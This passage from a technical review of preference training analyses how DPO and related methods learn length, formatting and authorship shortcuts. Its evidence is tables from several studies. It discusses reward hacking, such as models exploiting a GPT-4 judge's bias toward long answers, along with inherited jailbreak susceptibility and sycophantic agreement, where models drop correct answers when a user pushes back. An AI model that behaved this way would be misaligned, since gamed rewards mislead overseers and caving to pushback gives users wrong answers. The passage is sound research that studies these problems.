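| Short winners only | DPO | 34.50 | 6.00 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| Short winners only | SamPO | 41.70 | 33.93 | 36.35 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | DPO | 42.61 | 43.76 | 35.86 | 51.97 |
| All pairs | SamPO | 42.68 | 44.12 | 40.15 | 52.81 |

DPO's performance collapsed when the preferred answer in every training pair was the shorter one, and IFEval accounted for more than half of the fall in the average score. Lu and colleagues attribute this to DPO underestimating the reward of short, good answers. A learned preference for shortness would also explain it. The subset has no pairs in which the longer answer is preferred, so nothing in the data stops DPO from making longer answers less and less likely. The model might then stop before it had followed the instructions. Measuring the length of the models' answers could distinguish between these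 explanations, which the benchmark scores can't do.

SamPO prevented the collapse, but its average on the short subset is almost the same as the starting model's. It may have kept the model from learning a bad cue but taught it little about quality. On the full dataset, SamPO's advantage over DPO comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA. Another DPO run on the full dataset in the same paper averaged 52.80, so SamPO's lead on these benchmarks could be ordinary variation between runs.

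### Repairs to the loss

The main repairs keep the DPO loss and change the margin inside it. Park and colleagues add a length penalty to the reward that the model is supposed to maximise. After the same derivation as for DPO, the margin becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big).$$

The penalty has a plus sign because it raises the margin for pairs whose preferred answer is longer, which leaves the model less to learn from them. With $\alpha=0.01$ and answers of 300 and 100 tokens, the extra term is 2 when the longer answer is preferred. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.12. If the shorter answer is preferred, the weight rises to 0.88.

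The length penalty brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. On HH, after two passes through the data, a penalised run with $\beta=0.1$ had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers little more than half as long. This gain is more convincing because the judge was GPT-4, which is known to favour long answers. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, and after that its answers grew longer without any further improvement in win rate. Park and colleagues suggest that it quickly exploits the judge's bias towards length and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

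The penalised models still wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model. This conflicts with the stopping calculation, which predicts answers of about 10 tokens on HH with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$. Something other than the average length gap must have pushed lengths up. Park and colleagues found that length explained little of the variance in implicit reward on answers from the dataset, but 30% to 46% of it on the DPO models' own answers. They conclude that the models exploit the implicit reward on kinds of answer that the training data didn't cover.

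Per-token normalisation replaces the sums with averages:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\ell_t(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\ell_t(y_l).$$

In the example with a log-ratio of 0.02 per token, this margin is zero whichever answer wins. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits this version to Ahrabian and colleagues, and describes its outputs as more concise and its training as more stable. SimPO also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, the margin is

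$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a gap that the winner should exceed. When the SimPO researchers added length normalisation to ordinary DPO, it helped significantly in only one of their settings, where the preference data had a strong length bias. That is what one would expect if DPO amplifies an imbalance in the data rather than creating one.

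SamPO instead takes a random sample of tokens from the longer answer. If $m$ is the length of the shorter answer, the margin is

$$\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\ell_t(y_l),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=m.$$

With equal log-ratios per token, this is also zero. Lu and colleagues prefer it to averaging because averaging smooths out differences between tokens.

They compared several of these methods on UltraFeedback. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A statistical correction removes some of the advantage of long answers. The hybrid method adds the SFT loss on chosen answers to the DPO loss.

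| Method | Tulu 2 13B: win rate | Tulu 2 13B: tokens | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.99% | 262 | 22.92% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.02% | 372 | 23.20% | 422 |
| Length penalty | 13.40% | 250 | 27.44% | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.84% | 336 | 31.29% | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.60% | 339 | 32.01% | 375 |
| DPO and SFT hybrid | 13.45% | 308 | 20.62% | 380 |

All four alternatives produced shorter answers than DPO, but only SamPO improved the win rate for both models. An averaging version of DPO, tested on Tulu 2, had an answer length of 283 tokens and a win rate of 14.53%.

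The results on HH and TL;DR are less consistent. SamPO cut the average HH answer from 250 tokens to 113, but its TL;DR summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. The length penalty hardly shortened HH answers, which still averaged 246 tokens, in contrast to Park and colleagues' results. SimPO made HH answers too short, at an average of 15 tokens. In one case it replied "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links.

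Liu and colleagues propose a milder fix, which keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. They multiply the log-probabilities of these extra tokens by a number between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 ignores the extra tokens. Across three families of models, answers were 10% to 40% shorter than with DPO, and scores on reasoning tests improved.

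### Tasks that need long answers

Training a model to give shorter answers can reduce its performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report from Ant Group's Ling team, describes a trial of length-regularised DPO during the development of the Ling models. The regularisation shortened answers, but ordinary DPO performed better overall, particularly in maths and coding. The team hypothesises that hard problems in these fields often need long solutions, and that the regularisation suppresses what the model learns from them.

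The formula for the length penalty makes this plausible. Suppose a correct solution has 900 tokens because it includes the necessary steps, while a wrong one has 300. With $\alpha=0.01$, the penalty adds 6 to the margin and the pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0025, so the model would learn almost nothing from this pair.

The report gives no scores for this comparison, and other evidence is mixed. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the length penalty lowered Tulu 2's GSM8K score from 43.4% with DPO to 40.7%, but raised Llama 3's from 75.6% to 76.1%. The reasoning gains that Liu and colleagues report also suggest that length control doesn't always harm maths. A fixed penalty per token is probably the riskiest fix for such tasks, because the total penalty grows with the length gap, however good the longer answer is.

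The Ling team kept ordinary DPO and, in its second phase, added an SFT loss on the chosen answers with a weight of 0.05. They did this to stop the probability of good answers from falling, not to control length.

### Recent training recipes

Some open recipes now use per-token normalisation. *Olmo 3* used it in 2025 with $\beta=5$, and *Limite 1B*, a November 2026 technical report on a small language model, uses the same method and value. The stated reason is that a summed reward makes the margin grow with the number of tokens, so the margin partly reflects length instead of quality.

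A $\beta$ of 5 is on a different scale from the usual 0.1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts between the two scales by multiplying the ordinary $\beta$ by the typical length of an answer. An ordinary $\beta$ of 0.05 becomes a normalised value of 18.2 for a dataset with a typical length of 364.5 tokens, and 13.6 for one with a typical length of 272 tokens.

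By the same conversion, a normalised $\beta$ of 5 corresponds to 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens, but to 0.01 for answers of 500. Normalisation removes the advantage that comes from the number of tokens, but DPO can still favour a closing phrase, and a lower effective $\beta$ raises the optimal rate of any phrase that is more common among preferred answers. A developer who normalises for length without adjusting $\beta$ for longer answers could therefore reduce the length shortcut but strengthen shortcuts based on such phrases.

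### Code completions that run too long

The code-completion experiment in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, in which SFT held up and DPO collapsed, is also relevant to response length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs. In each pair, the chosen completion was the original code, and the rejected one contained a plausible mistake, such as an invented method name.

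The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps in code. The table gives the percentage of completions that exactly matched the original, before and after the researchers cut off any lines beyond the correct number.

| Model | Lines cut off | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| 3B | Yes | 52.0 | 59.2 | 16.9 | 59.9 |
| 7B | No | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
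| 7B | Yes | 48.8 | 61.8 | 25.8 | 62.4 |

Text that runs past the gap may explain only part of DPO's failure. After DPO, the 7B model wrote too much. Cutting off the extra lines raised its completions' average similarity to the correct code from 0.36 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. But exact matches rose by only 1.6 points, so most completions were still wrong. The cut would not remove extra text at the end of a correct line, which might explain some of the remaining errors.

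The excess length probably did not come from a preference for long answers in the data. Most of the planted mistakes changed a single name, and one kind added a false argument, which would make the rejected completion slightly longer. Both completions in a pair also ended at the same point, so DPO got little signal about where to stop, while SFT trained on the end of every chosen completion. The starting models already wrote too much, since they also gained from the cut. ORPO, which includes the SFT loss, did as well as SFT, so training against bad answers was not harmful in itself.

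SFT also produced a habit of writing short answers in the smaller model. Nearly all the training completions were about one line long. On a separate test with 118 gaps of several lines, the 3B model's exact matches fell from 27.1% to 11.0% after SFT, which the researchers attribute to the model cutting its answers short. DPO lowered the score less, to 19.5%, while ORPO lowered it to 9.3%. The 7B model apparently did not develop the habit from the same training data, since its score on this test rose from 16.1% to 22.9% after SFT.

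## Writing style that reveals which model wrote an answer

Models differ in how long their answers are and in how often they use bold text, numbered lists or a box around the final answer. If one model wrote all the chosen answers in a preference dataset and another wrote all the rejected ones, any feature that reveals which model wrote an answer also shows whether that answer was chosen.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) build datasets by having a stronger model write every chosen answer and a weaker one, usually from the same family, write every rejected answer, without checking which answer is better. They hypothesise that DPO can improve a model by training it on the difference in quality (the delta), even when the chosen answers are no better than those the model already writes.

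### Gains from answers that SFT can't use

In their first test, Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback answers written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained two Llama models on what remained, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the chosen answers. In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen answers itself and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

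| Model trained | Source of the pairs | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weaker models in UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker models in UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

SFT lowered the average every time, while DPO raised it, though only by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, which makes this comparison fairer than most in the previous sections. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the second test, the average fell to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was labelled as preferred.

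Geng and colleagues also tried the method at full scale on an SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, an openly developed model. The original Tülu 3 recipe uses answers from much larger models, and having GPT-4o rank them costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B's answers as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe. GPT-4o ranked the 3B model's answer higher in 80.5% of pairs.

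With other pairs of Qwen models, SFT helped only when the model that wrote the chosen answers was stronger than the Tülu checkpoint. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the checkpoint more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, the checkpoint had already gone through SFT on strong answers, so further SFT may have had little room to improve it. Using DPO to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made the checkpoint worse.

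Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Each is a vector, and its cosine similarity with the correct vector measures how good it is. Call these similarities $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training starts by improving the student if

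$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle u, v\rangle.$$

Here $u$ is the part of the student's vector that is unrelated to the right answer, and $v$ is the same part of the difference between the two teachers' vectors. The left side grows with the quality gap. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. If the teachers' errors are random and there are many dimensions, the right side is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% help a student that is 80% accurate.

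Unlike random draws, two real language models can differ consistently in style. One may use bold text much more often than the other on every kind of prompt, and the student may already overuse bold text.

### From three bold sections to eighty-one

In a test even more relevant to shortcuts, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of bold section headings, then trained the same model on them. The table shows the average number of bold sections it wrote for new prompts that asked for them.

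| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The chosen answers all had three sections, and the trained model wrote 81.1, about 27 times as many. The paper counts this as a success because it defines more sections as better for this test. If the number of sections is instead a spurious feature, training amplified it to an extreme degree. In one example, the model put almost every word in bold.

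This fits the one-feature calculation, in which DPO has no stopping point when the data contain no counterexamples. When both answers in each preference pair had three sections, DPO barely changed the number of sections the model wrote, while SFT on three-section answers lowered it.

SFT also overshot its examples, most clearly when it went from 9 sections to 24.6. The matching condition does not predict this, and Geng and colleagues don't explain it. A few answers that repeat headings without stopping could raise the average a lot. The size of DPO's overshoot may be partly due to how the researchers chose its settings, since they kept those that did best on a validation set, presumably those that produced the most sections.

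### What DPO learns from two fixed writers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive DPO's optimum for chosen answers that come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected answers that come independently from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In delta learning, $\pi_w$ is the stronger model and $\pi_l$ the weaker one, so the ratio measures how much more likely the stronger model is to have written a given answer. A statistician would use the same ratio to guess which model wrote the answer, so DPO's ideal implicit reward is a test of authorship. It rewards quality, because the stronger model is more likely to write correct answers, but it also rewards every other habit that distinguishes that model from the weaker one.

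Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that a model is unlikely to become much better than those answers. Geng and colleagues found instead that once the chosen answers were as good as the trained model's own, improving them further made little difference. The formula is consistent with both results. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, two terms cancel and DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen answers, as SFT would. If they come from a weaker model, the optimum can go well beyond the chosen answers, as it did with the bold sections.

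A model can also pick up habits other than style from the models that wrote its training answers. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1. After Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu checkpoint to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's, the checkpoint's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect this happened because the preferred model was the less resistant of the two. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to 82.0, with a Llama pair whose stronger model was more resistant. The rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured after DPO also came from delta-learning data.

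### How well one habit identifies the winner

Curci and colleagues apply their accuracy measure to data from two fixed writers. Suppose the writer of the chosen answers uses a feature at rate $p_c$ and the writer of the rejected answers at rate $p_r$. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when the two answers match, is right with probability

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r).$$

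The classifier's accuracy depends on the absolute size of the gap between the two models' use of the feature, because when the weaker model uses it more, the classifier can pick the answer without it. Suppose the stronger model, which writes the chosen answers, uses bold text in 70% of answers and the weaker one in 30%. In 49% of pairs, only the chosen answer has bold text. In another 42%, the two answers match, and the classifier gets half of these right. Its accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%, or one half plus half of the 40-point gap.

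The formula doesn't need Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two models write independently. A pair in which both answers have the feature adds equally to both rates, so it doesn't change the gap. The formula therefore also holds for datasets ranked by a judge. Single-pair data is worse only if the gaps are larger.

They argue that the gaps will usually be smaller with a pool of writers, because the average gap over all the pairs is then what matters. If bold text is 40 points more common in the chosen answers for half the pairs and 40 points less common for the other half, the average gap is zero and the classifier does no better than chance. But the gaps won't cancel if stronger models generally use more bold text.

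A shortcut can also work within each subject even when it doesn't show up in the average. Suppose the stronger writer uses bold text in 80% of maths answers and 20% of coding answers, while the weaker writer does the reverse. Bold text is useless as a cue overall, but a model that can tell maths from coding can use it to pick the stronger writer's answer 80% of the time. Weak cues are also more accurate in combination. If three independent features each appear in 70% of the stronger writer's answers and 30% of the weaker writer's, choosing the answer with more of them picks the stronger writer's about 84% of the time.

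### Single pairs against a judged pool

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models had written the original answers, and a language model had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced all the originals with answers from a single pair of models, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. They trained with DPO, using per-token normalisation, for 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each.

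The table shows how often the chosen answer was longer, the median difference in length, and the change in OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks.

| Writer of chosen answers | Writer of rejected answers | Chosen answer longer | Median gap, characters | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models (original data) | Many models | 55.3% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | +0.46 |
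| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 | −0.44 |

The single pairs changed the score by −0.14 points on average, compared with +4.80 for the original data. Length doesn't explain this well, because the OLMo pairs had almost no length gap and still lowered the score, while the Qwen pairs had large gaps and raised it slightly.

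Curci and colleagues therefore looked at style. They described each answer to a set of GSM8K maths problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points, boxed answers and the number of mathematical symbols. They then used a simple classifier to separate chosen answers from rejected ones using only these features. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one, so 50% is chance. The AUROC was 83% for one pair of writers and 100% for another. One of these pairs was an OLMo pair with little length bias.

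The classifier's perfect accuracy proves that the shortcut was available on maths problems, but not that DPO used it. Curci and colleagues didn't report the same test for the original data, so it isn't clear how much easier the single pairs were to separate than the original pairs.

Their evidence that DPO did use such shortcuts comes from reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. It was about 27 percentage points higher with single pairs than with the original data, yet benchmark scores improved less. They interpret this as reward hacking, where a model increases its reward without getting better at the task. This interpretation assumes that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers was the same in both datasets. The difference may well have been larger between Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B than between two answers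 from the original pool, which would also make the pairs easier to rank. The judge's labels may have been noisier too.

Changing only the style of the answers would have been a much stronger test. The researchers considered this impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. They could still have removed the 11 known features from the maths answers and trained again.

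The experiment also didn't include an SFT run on the chosen answers, so it compares two kinds of data for DPO and can't show that DPO is more prone to style shortcuts than SFT. SFT on those answers would also copy the stronger model's formatting.

The results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with answers from a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models, and to 54.8 with the original OLMo 2 preference data. One possible reason is the choice of models that wrote the answers. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), perhaps because the weaker model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A model could learn something useful by avoiding such answers. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that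 hit the limit.

The size of the trained model may matter too. Curci and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. They expect the same mechanism in larger models but did not test any.

### Adding more writers

If the writing of two models is too easy to tell apart, using more models should help. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they picked two tiers, drew one model from each, and labelled the higher-tier model's answer as chosen, without having a judge compare the answers.

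The table shows changes in the average over seven benchmarks. For each model, it includes the best of the five single pairs and the average of all five.

| Model trained | Average single pair | Best single pair | Nine writers | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
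| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine writers gave better results than the average single pair for every model except Mistral, but better results than the best single pair for only two of the four models. Mistral is also an exception to the claim that single pairs do worse than the original data, because its best single pair did better.

Most of the benefit was on IFEval, the instruction-following test. With IFEval excluded, the average change for Qwen1.5 4B falls from +0.2 with single pairs to −0.9 with nine writers. The two smaller models still gain, but only by about 0.4 points.

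The nine-writer dataset also only partly tests the theory. Curci and colleagues prove that pooling removes a style cue when the choice of winner depends only on quality and style is unrelated to quality. In this dataset, the winner depended on the writer's tier. Top-tier models wrote only chosen answers and bottom-tier models wrote only rejected ones, so a model that could recognise all nine writers could still rank every pair correctly from style alone. Recognising nine writers is harder than recognising two, which may be why the effect was modest. In a stricter test, each writer would appear equally often among the chosen and rejected answers.

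Another experiment gives less reason to expect gains from simply mixing writers. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on delta-learning data from several model families. Training on all the pairs together did worse than training on the best single pair. Training a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on each pair of writers and then merging the adapters did better. With three pairs of writers, this raised the average score on reasoning tests by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair. Beating the best pair is harder than beating the average, and the results of Curci and colleagues are also mixed by that standard.

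### Bold text and lists in a few hundred pairs

A model can learn a formatting shortcut that appears in only part of the dataset. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on pairs of answers that were identical apart from the formatting. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted answer about half the time.

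| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs before the additions, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs. About 100 pairs were enough for a reward model to learn a clear preference for lists. Each test used 200 pairs, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the smallest increase for bold text could be due to chance.

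The one-feature calculation helps to explain why so few pairs were enough, because Zhang and colleagues had removed every possible counterexample. In ordinary data, where some formatted answers lose, a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect.

They next used a reward model with both biases to rank a Llama 3 8B model's own answers, then trained the model on the best and worst answers in each set. After one round of DPO, the share of its answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 4.2%, and the share with lists rose from 27% to 45%. With three rounds, in which the model wrote new answers each time and the reference model was also updated, the shares reached 27% and 56%. The same model wrote both answers in every pair, so a biased judge can create a style shortcut even when the answers don't come from different writers.

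Part of the increase may not come from the added pairs. In a related test, DPO made both kinds of formatting more common even when no biased pairs were added to the reward model's training data. There was no SFT run on the winning answers, and the paper doesn't report how often those answers used bold text or lists. The increases are therefore measured only against the checkpoint, and may not be amplification of the formatting in those answers.

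Deleting every training pair that contained bold text or lists brought the reward model's preferences close to 50%. But this removed 57% of the pairs and made the model worse at judging quality. Adding a loss term that separated formatting from the quality score reduced the bias about as much and mostly preserved the model's ability to judge quality.

### Reasoning quality as a competing explanation

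Delta learning could also work mostly because the stronger writer reasons better, with style contributing little. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems by training Nemotron 8B, a reasoning model. Nemotron got worse after SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker model, but improved after DPO that preferred those solutions to ones from s1-3B. DPO on pairs of DeepSeek-R1 solutions with verified labels produced a similar gain.

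The researchers then used stronger models to write the chosen solutions. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores improved. Another language model rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether each step followed from the one before, and the gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to about 2. Lee and colleagues attribute the better scores to this wider gap in reasoning quality. But changing the writer also changes the style, so this experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning quality from the effect of style.

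Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the effect of quality from that of style. They used the same two models, s1-32B and s1-3B, but selected the pairs with the largest gaps in quality. Training on 5,000 selected pairs worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500, and step-by-step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection. The labels identified which model wrote each answer equally well in both datasets, so the advantage probably came from the quality gap, unless the selected pairs also differed more in style.

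Lee and colleagues also removed the difference between writers by taking both solutions from Nemotron 4B and varying only which final answers were correct. Training raised the maths score from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones, and to 71.9% when both were incorrect. The score rose even when incorrect solutions were preferred to correct ones. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But if they picked the preferred solution arbitrarily when both were correct or both were incorrect, those pairs had no consistent difference in quality to learn from. Some of the gain may then be a general effect of training, which a run with randomly assigned labels could measure.

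## Sycophantic agreement learned from data that contains none

Blank and colleagues studied what they call sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. A developer can spot bold text by reading a sample of the data, but Blank and colleagues could not find any sycophantic agreement in the answers. Much of their data came from delta learning. They ran SFT and seven contrastive objectives on the same prompts and chosen answers, which few other experiments have done.

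### Measuring how often a model caves in

The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Blank and colleagues ran 49 models on its 14,042 test questions and kept 1,000 of the 1,032 that every model got right. This stops differences in knowledge from affecting the comparison, though it favours easy questions. After the correct answer, the user pushes back in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model must then reply with a single letter. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these second answers that are wrong, averaged over the 11 pushbacks.

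How often a model abandons a right answer depends heavily on how the pushback is worded. After SFT, OLMo 3 7B did so 65.4% of the time under one pushback and never under another. Six of the 11 pushbacks tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge the mistake, so the rate may partly measure obedience to an instruction. Others cite an expert, a textbook or research, which a person might reasonably treat as evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving way to unsupported pushback from updating on useful feedback, and argue that developers should reduce the first without losing the second. In the OLMo test, every first answer was right, so any change was for the worse.

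### The DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B

OLMo 3 7B gave in to pushback 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, left the rate at 33.0%. DPO raised the rate for 10 of the 11 pushbacks, and it stayed at zero for the other one.

The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, the delta-learning pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked both answers from the outputs of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each of the two large parts separately. According to the paper's full results, the GPT-judged pairs brought the rate to 21.1% and the delta-learning pairs brought it to 38.1% (35% in the main text).

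They then swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, so that the model learned to prefer Qwen3 0.6B's answers. The rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so this is strong evidence that the direction of the preference caused the change. The swap also lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often ran out of space before naming an option.

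Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, caves in only 13.6% of the time, so the model trained with DPO to prefer those answers is almost three times as sycophantic. The chosen answers contain no cases of caving in, so this isn't amplification in the strict sense.

### Why the teachers' log-ratio should matter

With two fixed writers, DPO's ideal implicit reward is a test of authorship, as in the previous section. If model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, this reward is, up to a constant for each prompt,

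$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}.$$

If the two teachers cave in to user pushback at rates $s_C$ and $s_R$, the reward for caving in is roughly $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. For Qwen3 32B and 0.6B this is $\ln(13.6/0.6)\approx3.1$, and with the labels swapped it is −3.1.

The formula applies when a user pushes back only if what the student learns about the two teachers on ordinary prompts generalises to those conversations. This is the weak step in the argument, because the training data contain almost no pushback, so DPO almost never compares the teachers' replies to it.

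To test the prediction, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on answers from different pairs of models, each pair from a single family (Qwen3, Llama 3 or OLMo 2). The log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variance in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$).

That fit depends heavily on one teacher. The published rates for these students and the original delta-learning one give almost the same $R^2$, 0.77. Six of the 16 learned from pairs that included Qwen3 0.6B, whose own rate is by far the lowest. Without those six, $R^2$ drops to about 0.18. Some of the individual pairs are more informative than the overall fit:

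| Writer of chosen answers (own rate) | Writer of rejected answers (own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

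Qwen3 14B caves in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, so preferring its answers should have lowered the student's rate a little. Instead, the rate rose from 12.5% to 24.5%, while preferring the 4B model's answers lowered it to 6.6%. Here, preferring the more capable teacher's answers seems to have raised the student's rate, regardless of that teacher's own rate. With the OLMo 2 pairs, however, the larger model caves in less, and so did students that preferred its answers. The teachers' rates probably matter, but so does some other difference between strong and weak models, perhaps how readily they follow a new instruction.

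### SFT against seven contrastive objectives

For the central comparison, Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint on the full OLMo 3 preference dataset in every run. One run continued SFT on the chosen answers. The others used DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and two versions of APO. IPO is designed to reach a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. APO-Zero is designed to make chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, while APO-Down makes both less likely but lowers the rejected ones more.

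| Training | Sycophantic agreement | Change in points | Second answers with no readable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 12.5% | | 2% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 21.3% | +8.8 | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | +19.1 | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | +19.9 | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | +21.1 | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | +26.7 | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | +29.9 | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | +31.6 | 0% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | +32.0 | 49% |

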